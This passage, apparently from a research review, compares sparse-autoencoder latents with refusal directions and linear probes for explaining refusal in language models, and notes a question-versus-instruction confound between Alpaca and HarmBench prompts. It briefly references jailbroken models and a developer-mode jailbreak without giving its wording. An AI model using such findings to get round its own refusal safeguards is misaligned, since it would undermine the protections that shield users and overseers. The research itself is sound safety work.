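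The results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that a jailbroken model can still represent the harm in a request. The refusal latents predicted the model's behaviour better than a general harm probe did. Yeo and colleagues didn't compare the latents with a probe that uses only the refusal direction, so it is unclear whether the latents predict its behaviour better than that direction does.

### Known and unknown parts of refusal

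*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the negative results for SAEs come from tasks where researchers already know which concept they want to detect or control. For those tasks, labelled examples are enough to find a direction. SAEs may be more useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to label.

Refusal as a whole is a known concept, so it makes sense that a single direction captures it well. Distinguishing harm from refusal doesn't require an SAE either, since Zhao and colleagues did it with directions, but they had to suspect the distinction first. Kumar and Ahuja searched through SAE directions and found a less obvious signal, for computer code, in their developer-mode jailbreak. Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts would not have singled out that signal.

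SAE latents also helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. One of the latents that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless prompts, from Alpaca, included questions, while the harmful prompts, from HarmBench, were all instructions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes, and these changes probably helped the ordinary probe too. Researchers often compute refusal directions from these two datasets, so some of those directions may partly encode whether a prompt is a question.

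Even here, SAEs may not be necessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods detected accidental patterns in datasets about as well as SAEs did. According to Smith and colleagues, one such method was to read the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. The DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority after its own results and others like them, though it still considers SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behaviour. Researchers could make a direct comparison for refusal with little effort by reading the texts whose activations extend furthest along the refusal direction and checking whether they reveal the same components as the latents do.
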